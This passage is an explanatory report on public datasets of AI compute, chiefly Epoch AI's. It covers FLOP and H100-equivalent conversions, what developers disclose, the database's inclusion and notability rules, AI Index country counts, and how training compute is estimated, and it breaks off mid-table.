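# Public datasets on AI compute: what they include, how they are documented, and how forecasters and policymakers use them

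## What AI compute is and why outsiders compile data on it

AI compute is the computing power used to develop and run artificial intelligence systems. Nearly all of it comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, which are processors built or suited for this work, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that publishes many of the public datasets on AI compute, estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held around 71 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Most of these companies do not publish how many chips they have or what they do with them, so outsiders estimate the numbers from company accounts, scientific papers, building permits and satellite images.

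### Operations, speed and number formats

The basic unit of AI compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit the training data, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Epoch AI lists the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

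Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, also takes operations. The training total is fixed once training ends, but inference adds operations for as long as people use the model. Developers also use compute for experiments, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists research, training and inference as separate uses. A figure for one model's training compute therefore covers only part of the compute its developer used.

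Speed is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. This is easy to confuse with FLOP, the number of operations, because chip makers write the speed as "FLOPS". A chip's speed also depends on the number format's precision, which is how many bits the chip uses to store each number. Using fewer bits makes the numbers less exact but the arithmetic faster. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, halving the precision doubles the speed as a rough rule, and the formats common in AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

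For the H100, the chip usually used as a yardstick, Nvidia advertises 1,979 teraFLOPS (trillions of operations per second) at 16 bits and 3,958 at 8 bits. Both figures carry an asterisk because they assume sparsity, a technique that doubles the chip's nominal speed by skipping a regular pattern of zeros in a model's numbers. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its own cluster, explains that the speeds without sparsity are half as large. The H100's ordinary ("dense") peak is therefore about 989 teraFLOPS at 16 bits and 1,979 at 8 bits. Epoch AI uses dense speeds, so anyone who mixes its data with the advertised figures will be off by a factor of two.

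Even the dense peak is a ceiling. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and utilization is the share of peak speed that a real training run achieves. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 H100s at 16 bits for 90 days (7,776,000 seconds) with a utilization of 40 percent:

10,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At that pace, the same cluster would need about four years to reach the total for Grok 4. If utilization were 30 percent, the result would be a quarter lower, and often only the developer knows the actual utilization.

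### The H100-equivalent

Companies own many kinds of chips, so the number of chips is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of chip shipments, converts chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. The ratio for Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. The world total was more than 15 million H100e in January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

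The A100, Nvidia's flagship before the H100, makes a convenient worked example. Its 8-bit peak is about 6.24 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

6.24 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.979 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 0.315

A thousand A100s then count as 315 H100e. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* uses the same ratio in one row of its data, converting 147,645 A100s from early 2022 to 46,554 H100e.

This conversion can mislead for older chips. The H100 was the first Nvidia generation with an 8-bit floating-point format, and Nvidia compares that format with the A100's 16-bit options. The A100's 8-bit speed applies to whole numbers, which suit inference much better than training. If one developer trains at 16 bits on A100s and another trains at 8 bits on H100s, each A100 does about 0.16 of an H100's work, half of what the conversion suggests. The conversion can also undercount chips with no fast 8-bit mode. A chip that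 peaks at 10¹⁴ operations per second at 16 bits counts as 0.05 H100e, but if both chips do 16-bit work, it should count as 0.10.

Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy and argues that the choice of format rarely matters, because halving the bits usually doubles the speed. That holds between chips that support the same formats, but not when a new generation adds one, as Nvidia's Blackwell chips did with fast 4-bit arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimated the American lead over China in AI compute produced in 2026 at 21-fold using Blackwell's 8-bit speed and 49-fold using its 4-bit speed, assuming no chip exports to China and no smuggling.

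Arithmetic speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which both matter a good deal for inference. In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced an index that includes them. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6 times.

### What companies keep private

Model developers have become less open about compute. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness and found that training data and training compute were among the topics on which they disclosed least. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may come from new indicators and the addition of several companies in 2025, but most of the companies scored in both years also went down. AI21 Labs, one of the more open developers,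 is a clearer example. It reported 6.00 × 10²³ FLOP of training compute in 2024 and gave no figure in 2025. When a developer reports no usable details, Epoch AI roughly estimates training compute from the model's benchmark scores, as explained in its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*.

Chip makers and cloud companies withhold different information about their AI chips. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the resulting gaps. Nvidia discloses the most. AMD reports one revenue figure for its data center division and does not regularly separate AI chips from ordinary server processors. Google does not disclose how many TPUs it buys, so the TPU estimate starts from the earnings statements of Broadcom, which supplies them. The estimate for Amazon's Trainium2 chips starts from two large campuses that hold an estimated 1.3 million. These were judged to be about half of the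 total, which gave a range of 2 to 3 million.

Even the locations of data centers can be hard to establish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* reports that no comprehensive public database of sites exists, and it finds inconsistencies between company announcements and satellite images of two sites. Satellite images cannot show the chips inside the buildings.

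In *What is Epoch?* (2025), Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, argues for compiling such data anyway. Without such efforts, he says, most information about AI stays with a few people close to the technology, and policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view.

### Four things to count

Public datasets on AI compute count models, chips, clusters or data centers. Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, which serves the AI developer Anthropic, could appear in all four kinds. A dataset of chip sales would include its roughly one million Trainium2 chips. A dataset of clusters, which are large groups of accelerators on a continuous campus, would list those chips as one cluster. A dataset of data centers would cover the site's halls, substations and cooling equipment, with electrical power as a main measure. A dataset of models could include any model Anthropic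 trains there, along with the compute used to train it.

Adding these figures together would count the same hardware several times. The figures also refer to different moments, since a chip may be sold months before anyone switches it on, and a data center may be visible from space long before it contains any chips. Sales figures also do not show who is using the hardware. At New Carlisle, for example, the owner and the main user are different companies.

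Datasets differ just as much in coverage, the share of what exists that they record. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) puts coverage at 10 to 20 percent of the world's GPU clusters by computing power as of early 2025, with 43 percent for Meta and 0 percent for Apple. A ranking of companies from those records would partly reflect how much each one had made public. Coverage is much higher in the chip sales data, because five designers account for the large majority of the world's AI compute. No one knows how many AI models exist, and Epoch AI describes its list of them as non-exhaustive.

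### Epoch AI

Epoch AI's pages variously date its founding to 2021 and 2022. According to its *Making sense of AI*, volunteers began collecting data on machine learning models in 2021 and set up the organization after their 2022 paper on trends in training compute did well. Its *Epoch impact report 2022* dates the founding to April 2022. *Announcing Epoch* lists a founding team of seven, with the nonprofit Rethink Priorities as fiscal sponsor, an arrangement in which an established charity handles a new group's money and legal status. Epoch AI became an independent nonprofit with its own board in early 2025. It raised $10.3 million that year, spent $5 million and had 21 full-time staff, according to Epoch AI (2026).

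Most of Epoch AI's money comes from Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker formerly named Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI's *Support us* page lists donations of $70,000 or more up to October 2026, and Coefficient Giving gave about $47.8 million of these, roughly 95 percent of the total shown. That includes $22.7 million in October 2026 and $2.74 million earmarked for a public tracker of data centers. Epoch AI also earns fees from clients, which have included Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI, the British government, the EU's AI Office and the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Several of these clients either appear in its data or have a financial stake in what the data show. Epoch AI also invests some of its own funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

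However, Epoch AI has published some rules for its work. It does not lobby or recommend policies, although it may describe a policy's effects, such as how many developers a compute threshold would cover. When considering a partner, it asks whether it will keep full editorial independence over anything it publishes and whether the work will be public, with exceptions for sensitive government work. It aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidizing its clients.

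The rules have not always been enough. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and Epoch AI told only the contributors who asked. In the 2025 statement, Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to disclose funders from the start in future. The episode did not involve the compute data. Epoch AI publishes notes on how it reached individual compute estimates, so readers can redo the arithmetic, which is a better safeguard than a promise. For Chinese clusters, however, it withholds names and exact values. Outsiders are also less able to check how it chooses what to track.

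### Paid data and the open license

Commercial research firms cover many of the same topics in more detail. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* tracks more than 5,000 facilities and over 200 companies, with forecasts to 2032. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it splits the megawatts in each building between training and inference, a breakdown mostly missing from public data. Customers receive an Excel workbook with a year of quarterly updates, and have to ask the sales team for the price and license terms. A subscription to the firm's newsletter does not include the model.

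Some free data relies on paid research. You et al. rely directly on estimates from outside analysts, including SemiAnalysis, for Huawei's chips, and also draw on the research firm Omdia for Amazon's. Readers can trace the calculations back to the analysts' numbers but usually can't see how the analysts arrived at them.

Epoch AI releases its data under CC BY 4.0, a standard license from the nonprofit Creative Commons. Anyone may copy the data, adapt it and sell the result, and Epoch AI cannot withdraw that permission from people who keep to the license's terms. By contrast, copying a whole table from a site that only lets people view its material may breach copyright or the site's terms. According to Creative Commons' summary, *Attribution 4.0 International*, users of CC BY 4.0 material must give credit, link to the license and indicate any changes. They may not imply that the owner endorses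 them or add legal or technical restrictions. The license comes with no warranty, so users bear the risk of errors in the data.

### Reproducing a result from a file that changes daily

Users get the data as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) offers one at a fixed web address, updated daily, with a few lines of code to load it and a suggested citation that ends with the date of access.

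That date records when someone downloaded the file, but it doesn't let anyone recover that version. A month later, the same address returns different contents, with new models and possibly revised estimates for old ones. The database changes quickly enough that Epoch AI has described it as containing over 2,000 models in one place, over 3,200 in another and over 3,500 in a third. If a researcher fits a trend to the file and publishes the growth rate, a year later nobody may be able to reproduce the result or tell whether the method or the data caused the difference.

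Dated snapshots would solve this, but Epoch AI does not appear to offer them for compute data. Its dataset index lists each compute file at a single undated address, whereas the survey data on AI use come in files named by month. The documentation includes a changelog, and the model records show when they were last modified. Readers can use these to identify a row that has changed, but not to recover its earlier value.

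Third parties fill the gap only by chance. DataHub, a site that hosts public datasets, has a copy of the model data marked 19 March 2026. That copy needs some caution, since the site lists about 21,600 rows for a database of some 3,500 models, probably because it counts line breaks inside the long text notes. It is safer for researchers to save the file on the day of the analysis and publish it with their results. CC BY 4.0 allows this if they credit Epoch AI, link to the license and mark any changes.

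## Which AI models get into Epoch AI's database

Epoch AI's database of AI models started as the data for a single paper. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected 123 "milestone" models dating back to 1952 and recorded how much compute it took to train them. OpenAI's 2018 analysis of the same trend had used 15 models.

A milestone model had to have a learning component, come with experimental results and advance the state of the art, which means beating the best earlier result on some task. It also had to meet at least one of four criteria: more than 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important advance in the state of the art, or use in a notable setting. These criteria are hard to judge for new models, so Sevilla and colleagues made what they called a subjective selection of models from 2020 onward.

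By November 2026, Epoch AI had 3,731 models in the database, about 30 times the original number. Part of that growth comes from a wider scope, because staff also record models they come across in other research, for example on algorithmic progress or AI for biology, and many of these are not milestones. Notable models, the nearest equivalent of the old milestones, numbered 1,128 in November 2026, about nine times the original list. In July 2025, Epoch AI extended the database's documentation from notable models to every model on record.

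### Three tests for entry

Annotators first check a new candidate against three Epoch AI requirements. There must be reliable documentation that the model exists and is relevant to machine learning. The model must include a learning component, so a chess program made only of hand-written rules would fail. And someone must have trained the model.

According to the documentation, the database includes the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator, one of the first neural learning systems, because other sources confirm that it existed, even though it has no paper of its own. *Theory of neural-analog reinforcement systems and its application to the brain model problem* is also historically significant, but the database excludes it because it is purely theoretical and has no trained model.

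The requirements were slightly different in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* required an entry in every mandatory field but did not explicitly require the model to have been trained. The only mandatory fields were the model's name, its publication date and an automatic record of the last edit. A compute figure was optional then and still is, which is why most models in the database don't have one.

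Many models come in several sizes or as a series of checkpoints saved during training. Annotators prefer to add the version that used the most compute, and they add others if those are notable in their own right. The 2024 guide listed a column for excluding smaller models in a family from statistics, so that one architecture would not be overrepresented. The November 2026 list of fields does not include that column.

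### Six ways to be notable

A model that passes the entry tests is added to the database. The annotator then decides whether to mark it as notable, and meeting any one of six criteria is enough.

**Citations.** A model needs more than 5,000 citations to meet this criterion. Epoch AI takes the counts from Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, or from Google Scholar where necessary. The documentation's example is *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, which advanced the state of the art in autonomous game playing. Few papers collect that many citations within a year or two, and a model released without a paper may never collect any.

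**Training cost.** The training compute must have cost more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model trained to date, whichever is greater. The threshold therefore rises above $1 million once any model costs more than $100 million, which has almost certainly happened. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 350 million H100-hours at 16-bit precision and 40 percent utilization, so the run would cost more than $100 million at any price above roughly 30 cents per chip-hour.

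The phrase "to date" could refer to the day a model came out or the day the annotator checks, so it is unclear whether some models qualify. Llama 2-70B, a 2023 Meta model used as the documentation's worked example, has a recorded cost of $1,102,561 and carries the training-cost label. It exceeds the fixed threshold by 10 percent but would probably fail a comparison with the most expensive model of 2026.

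To meet the use criterion, a model must have more than one million monthly active users. The database has no column for user numbers, so readers cannot apply a different threshold.

A model counts as **state of the art** if there is good reason to believe it was the best in existence at the time for "a task of genuine interest". The usual evidence is a top result on a recognized benchmark, a standard test for comparing models. A benchmark is recognized if it has at least 100 citations, or at least 10 submissions from three or more research groups, or a publication in a reputable peer-reviewed venue with the benchmark as a key result. Because any one of these is enough, quite specialized benchmarks can qualify.

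Annotators may also accept other evidence, such as a good study of user preferences. For example, Epoch AI included GraphCast, a weather forecasting model, after its developers compared it with other forecasting models on a weather database. The database is not itself a benchmark, but Epoch AI found the comparison convincing.

A model can qualify for its historical significance. Many early neural networks performed worse than rival methods but influenced later work. Annotators look for evidence of this influence in textbooks, reviews and citations in papers on later notable models.

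Epoch AI's staff can use their discretion to mark a model as notable if it fits none of the other descriptions but seems equally notable. This could include a model that offers the best performance at its price, even though it isn't the best at an important task.

The field that records why a model was included has only five possible values, and none of them covers staff discretion. Users can therefore filter out models that qualify on cost alone, but they have no direct way to filter out models that staff included at their discretion.

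*Scaling scaling laws with board games* (2021) is the documentation's example of a model that is not notable enough. The paper used small models, did not receive many citations and did not attempt a state-of-the-art result. The table of examples lists the model as one to leave out of the database entirely. But under the written rule, a trained and documented model belongs in the database whether or not it is notable. The example probably dates from when the documentation covered only notable models.

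### The frontier and large-scale flags

Two further flags depend on training compute alone. The frontier flag goes to models that ranked among the top five by training compute when they came out. In November 2026, 138 models had it, or 4 percent of the database. The compute needed to qualify rises as developers train larger models. A model can also drop from fifth to sixth, and so no longer qualify, if Epoch AI revises an older model's estimate upward or adds a large model that it had missed.

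The threshold for the large-scale flag is 10²³ FLOP, roughly the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. The flag went to 521 models, or 14 percent. Its column is named "Possibly over 1e23 FLOP" because it includes models that probably exceeded the threshold but have no known compute figure. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) explains that a list restricted to known figures would leave out models such as Anthropic's Claude 3 and OpenAI's video generator Sora. In October 2024 there were 127 confirmed and 94 probable cases, so a count based on the flag would have been 74 percent higher than a count of confirmed cases.

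Epoch AI searched for these models more systematically than for notable ones. Its staff checked the top performers on leading benchmarks, scanned repositories where developers upload models, followed announcements from prominent laboratories and searched news in fifteen languages besides English.

A model can count as large-scale without counting as notable. Reaching the large-scale threshold of 10²³ FLOP takes about 70,000 H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. Even at $3 an hour, that costs about $210,000, far below the training cost needed to qualify as notable. Because the compute threshold is fixed, more models will pass it as chips get cheaper, without being remarkable in any other way.

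### Changes missing from the changelog

Copies of Epoch AI's pages from different dates give different versions of the rules.

| Version | Citations needed | Training-cost test | Frontier flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original paper, February 2022 | 1,000 | No | None |
| Database guide, early 2024 | 1,000 | No | None |
| Documentation, June 2026 | 5,000 | Yes | Top 10 |
| Dataset's own page, July 2026 | 1,000 | In one answer, but not in another | Top 10 |
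| Documentation, November 2026 | Not given on the page that lists the fields | Yes | Top 5 |

In the summer of 2026, the dataset's page, which most visitors probably see first, thus differed on citations from the documentation. The page was also inconsistent about cost, which Epoch AI left out of its answer on what a notable model is but included in its answer on the types of model.

Epoch AI lists three changelog entries, from June 2024, May 2025 and July 2025, and does not mention the higher citation bar, the new cost test or the switch from ten frontier models to five in any of them. In the May 2025 entry, it wrote only that the criterion for the frontier flag "was clarified". That could refer to the switch, in which case other pages kept the old number for more than a year, or the switch could have come later. The guide from early 2024 had a fuller edit history, with eight entries in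 eight months, including one for renaming a column.

An unrecorded change in the criteria can look like a real trend. For example, a 2017 model might have 2,000 citations and no other claim to notability. If annotators apply the threshold of 5,000 citations only to new entries, that model stays notable but a later model with the same number of citations doesn't qualify, so later years seem to have had fewer notable models than they did. If they apply the new threshold to the whole database, the 2017 model is no longer notable, and the count for 2017 no longer matches figures already published. Counts for recent years would hardly change, because few of their models have had time to reach even 1,000 citations, so the growth in notable models would look steeper. The cost test also makes growth look steeper, since very few early models cost close to $1 million to train.

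Joining old frontier-flag data to new would create an artificial jump in compute, because the top five models use more compute on average than the top ten. A growth rate fitted to the combined series would be too high.

Users can avoid some of this by ignoring the flags. The database gives release dates and compute estimates, so users can recompute the top five or top ten from a single copy of the file. They can also easily redo the citation test for the 40 percent of models with a recorded citation count. The other notability criteria depend on judgment or on numbers that the database does not contain, and for those, users have to accept the flags as they stand on the day of the download.

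### How complete the records are

Epoch AI rates its coverage in words rather than percentages because the total number of models is unknown. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018, with 1,801 and 536 entries respectively in June 2026. Coverage of the same two fields between 2010 and 2018 is only fair, with 131 and 152 entries. Other fields, such as audio generation, are probably less complete in both periods. The database has only 215 models from before 2010, mostly taken from textbooks and reviews rather than from a systematic search. These early entries may therefore reflect which models later authors chose to mention as much as what researchers were building at the time.

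Epoch AI finds new models through a weekly automated search, and staff add others by hand. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months, so the most recent year in the database is always the least complete.

The columns also vary widely in how full they are. These are Epoch AI's figures for November 2026:

| Field | Models with an entry | Share of 3,731 |
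|---|---|---|
| Country of the developer | 3,640 | 98% |
| Parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) | 2,377 | 64% |
| Citations | 1,484 | 40% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Training hardware | 1,199 | 32% |
| Number of chips | 860 | 23% |
| Training time | 558 | 15% |
| Training cost | 225 | 6% |
| Utilization | 63 | 2% |

An analysis of training compute can use at most 1,429 models, and one that needs actual utilization can use 63. Many of the compute figures are estimates. The missing values are unlikely to be random, because they depend on what developers chose to publish and which models Epoch AI's staff made estimates for.

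Nearly every model has a publication date, but the date may be a placeholder. If the annotator knows only the month, they enter the 15th, and if they know only the year, they enter 1 July. This makes no difference to a trend over decades, but it could create false peaks in a monthly count, especially for older models.

### Country counts in the AI Index

The best-known numbers from the database appear in the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In the latest edition, Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) reports 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. These counts come from a copy of Epoch AI's data dated 12 February 2026.

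Stanford HAI warns that the list does not include every model. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so a model with authors in two countries counts twice. A few companies also have a large effect on the totals. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, compared with 2 for all of Europe.

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) is less cautious in its main takeaways, which refer to "notable frontier models" and say that the United States produces more "top-tier" models. In the database, frontier is a separate and much narrower category. Only 138 models have ever been flagged as frontier, while 95 models from 2025 alone were notable. A model can be notable without being top-tier, for example because it cost a few million dollars to train.

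Comparing editions causes a bigger problem. The Next Web (2026) reported that China's count had doubled from 15 the year before and that America's had grown more modestly. The earlier figures match a Fudan University summary, which gives 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024. But the 2026 edition reports that the number of releases fell in every major region between 2024 and 2025.

Both statements can be right because they compare different counts. The doubling compares an early 2025 count of 2024 models with an early 2026 count of 2025 models. The decline compares both years in the same 2026 copy. If American and Chinese releases both fell in that copy, it must have contained more than 50 American and more than 30 Chinese models for 2024. China's total for 2024 had therefore more than doubled within about a year of its first publication. Late additions probably explain much of this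 increase, since Stanford HAI notes that new and historic models are continually added. Changes to the rules may also have contributed.

Comparing years within one copy of the database is safer, but the reported decline is still weak evidence. The count fell from 98 models worldwide in 2024 to 95 in 2025, and annotators had an extra year to find the 2024 models.

In April 2026, South Korea's science ministry asked Stanford to recheck its count of notable South Korean models, and the count rose from 5 to 8, according to Ko's *美 스탠포드, 주목할 만한 韓 AI모델 ‘8개’로 정정*. The Stanford institute told ZDNet Korea that the number had changed because models were added or corrected as the database was updated (*스탠퍼드가 처음 선정한 '주목할 AI' 5개…"LG·네이버만 있었다*, 2026). Those three extra models alone would raise the world total for 2025 to 98, closing the gap with 2024.

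The first count also caused confusion in South Korea, because Stanford published the number without listing all the models. The head of Upstage, a Korean AI company, wrote on Facebook that its Solar model had contributed to the result. The original five were four models from LG and one from Naver, and Solar was one of three added later. The Korean reports give no new figures for other countries. If Stanford revised only South Korea's count, the ranking now compares South Korea's data from April with every other country's from February, and gives an advantage to countries whose governments ask for a revision.

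A few months later, in August 2026, four more Korean models entered the notable list, all from a government program to develop domestic AI. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *독파모 4개팀 AI 모델, 미 연구기관 ‘주목할 AI 모델’ 선정*, all four qualified under the cost test because they cost more than $1 million to train. At that point the list of new notable models for 2026 had 27 from the United States, 19 from China and 5 from South Korea, presumably including these four. Under the rules of early 2024, which had no cost test, South Korea might have had only one.

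SBS News' *독파모 4개 정예팀 모두 글로벌 지표서 '주목할 만한 모델' 등재* presented the listing as international recognition of Korean technology and described the database as a leading measure of national competitiveness in AI. The models may well be good, but the cost test measures only spending, and a government program backed the projects.

### What a curated list gains and loses

Sevilla and colleagues acknowledged that their first dataset favored models described in academic papers, because commercial developers published less. It also favored papers in English, which they did not consider a large problem, since notable work almost always appeared in English. That was reasonable in 2022, but it is harder to defend now that China accounts for nearly a third of the notable models in a year. The search in fifteen other languages helps, but Epoch AI designed it for large-scale models, so a small but influential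 model documented only in Chinese or Korean is still easier to miss than a similar one in English.

The bias towards academic papers may since have reversed. In the AI Index, companies working alone produced 87 of the 95 notable models in 2025, and universities working alone produced one. Much of this gap is surely real, because few universities can pay for large training runs, but the inclusion tests widen it. New models have not had time to gather 5,000 citations, and a university model is unlikely to cost over $1 million or attract a million monthly users. A new university model must therefore usually qualify on the state of the art, historical significance or staff discretion, while a company's model can also qualify on cost or use. Industry's 92 percent share is thus partly a product of the definition of notable, and it may fall a little as academic papers from 2025 collect citations.

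A model can also be left out because nobody suggests it and no search finds it. Companies that know about the database can suggest their own models, and in early 2024 Epoch AI paid people for identifying missing ones. Outside submissions went through a review, so a suggestion did not guarantee inclusion.

Counting every AI model instead would not be practical. GitHub, a code-sharing site, hosts about 5.6 million AI projects according to Stanford HAI, and most of them have little bearing on how much compute the leading developers use. A count based on public uploads would also miss closed models. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available only through an interface that lets programmers send requests to the developer's servers. People have to find these models by reading announcements and news reports, and when people choose which models to include, a written rule is better than none.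 Epoch AI also records the grounds for most of its choices, so a critic of the cost test can remove the models that depend on it and count again.

A longer list would not necessarily give better trends. Sevilla and colleagues considered what would happen if they added many less-cited models, which tend to use less compute. If these were spread evenly over time, the trend line would move down but keep its slope. But obscure models from recent years are much easier to find than those from the 1980s, so adding them would lower the recent end of the line and make long-run growth look slower.

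The list is therefore most useful for tracking the largest and best-known models, and less reliable for smaller, lesser-known ones. Epoch AI projects how many notable models will exceed various compute thresholds, and warns that it will undercount models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier, because smaller models are less likely to be notable or publicly documented. Similarly, a country whose developers mostly build small, specialized models could be very active and still have no models on the list.

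## How a training compute figure is estimated and labeled

If a developer publishes a model's training compute, an annotator copies the figure into Epoch AI's database. Otherwise the annotator has to estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods, based on the chips used and how long they ran, the size of the model and its training data, or the model's benchmark scores.

Chips often perform a multiplication and an addition as one step, which annotators count as two FLOP. For old models that used whole-number arithmetic, annotators count whole-number operations instead of floating-point ones. An operation counts the same at 8 bits as at 32, so two models with equal totals may have needed very different amounts of hardware.

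### From chips and hours

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Some developers report the number of chips and the training time as a single figure, such as 256 chip-days for 128 chips running for two days. Annotators take the peak speed from the chip's specifications for the number format in use. Utilization is typically 30 to 50 percent for large training runs. If the developer doesn't report it, annotators use a value from similar models of the same period.

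ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI released in 2020, required several assumptions. OpenAI wrote that its largest version took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the V100 is an Nvidia chip) but gave neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 16 bits, as seemed likely for a major company in 2020, which gives a peak of 125 teraFLOPS. It also assumed 30 percent utilization. A day has 86,400 seconds, so:

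2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10¹⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

The number format affects this estimate more than the utilization does. At 50 percent utilization, the result would be 67 percent higher. Most models before 2019 trained at 32 bits, and the V100's ordinary 32-bit speed is only about 15.7 teraFLOPS. If OpenAI was still using 32 bits in 2020, the true figure would be about 10²¹ FLOP, an eighth of the estimate.

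Chip-hours can be estimated from the cost of a training run. For Mistral Large, a 2024 model from the French company Mistral, Epoch AI divided the known training cost by a cloud provider's GPU price. The price is another possible source of error, since large customers rarely pay the advertised rate.

### From parameters and tokens

Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because the count doesn't depend on utilization. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, when the model computes its output, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much. Together they take 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

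training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If the model goes through the same data several times, the tokens count each time.

This shortcut works for dense transformers, the standard type of language model, in which every parameter works on every token. It is less accurate for small models. For the translation model in *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Epoch AI added up the operations layer by layer and got 3.1 × 10⁸ FLOP per token for the forward pass. Training took 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens, and tripling the forward pass accounts for the backward pass:

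3 × 3.1 × 10⁸ × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

The model has 213 million parameters, so the shortcut would give 9.6 × 10¹⁸, or 37 percent more. This is mainly because about 62 million of the parameters are in embedding layers, tables where the model looks up the numbers for each word without doing arithmetic. Embeddings are a much smaller share of the parameters in today's large models.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parts, so the formula must use active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

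6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would give a result 18 times too high.

DeepSeek also reported using 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, for a total of about 2.66 million chip-hours, which allows a check on the operation count. Epoch AI took the H800's 8-bit peak as 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second and found that the operation count implied a utilization of about 23 percent. Some commentators had accused DeepSeek of understating its costs, but Epoch AI argued that the reported hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. The hardware method can overestimate compute when utilization is this low. An annotator who knew only the chip-hours and assumed 40 percent utilization would have estimated nearly 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

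### Llama 2-70B, estimated both ways

Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B for both calculations, and Epoch AI's *Records* reproduces the annotator's notes. The Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, of which 1,720,320 went to the 70-billion-parameter model. The notes use a 16-bit peak of 311.84 teraFLOPS and a utilization of 40 percent:

1,720,320 × 3,600 × 3.1184 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP

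The model went through 2 trillion tokens once, so the operation count is:

6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP

The results differ by only 9 percent. Since one calculation starts from hardware and the other from the model and its data, this agreement is good evidence for both.

The recorded value is 8.1 × 10²³, about halfway between them. The documentation prints it without the exponent, but the exponent is almost certainly 23, because the record also gives a utilization of 41.92 percent, which is what 8.1 × 10²³ FLOP implies for those chip-hours at a peak of 312 teraFLOPS. The utilization was therefore probably calculated from the compute estimate, not measured by Meta. Anyone studying the database's few utilization figures should first read the notes for each one.

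### From benchmark scores

If a developer reports neither its hardware nor the size of its model, Epoch AI can work backward from test results. Models trained with more compute tend to score higher, and their scores follow an S-shaped curve called a sigmoid, starting near the level of guessing and flattening out near the maximum. In its simplest form, with the score *s* between 0 and 1 and the compute *C*, the curve is:

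s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

For each benchmark, Epoch AI fits a curve relating score to training compute, using models with known compute. The constants *k* and *m* set each curve's steepness and midpoint. To estimate a model's unknown compute, Epoch AI finds the compute that matches the model's score on each curve and takes the median. Where possible, it combines the result with other evidence, such as how many chips the developer had.

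Inverting the curve that predicts benchmark score from training compute gives an estimate of compute, but the estimate is less precise at high scores. At a score of 95 percent, an error of one percentage point shifts the estimated logarithm of compute about five times as much as it would at 50 percent. A benchmark that the best models have nearly solved therefore gives little information about their compute.

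Epoch AI tested the method by hiding the compute of models for which it was known and estimating it from their scores. These are the results for models it held out one at a time:

| Model | Actual compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
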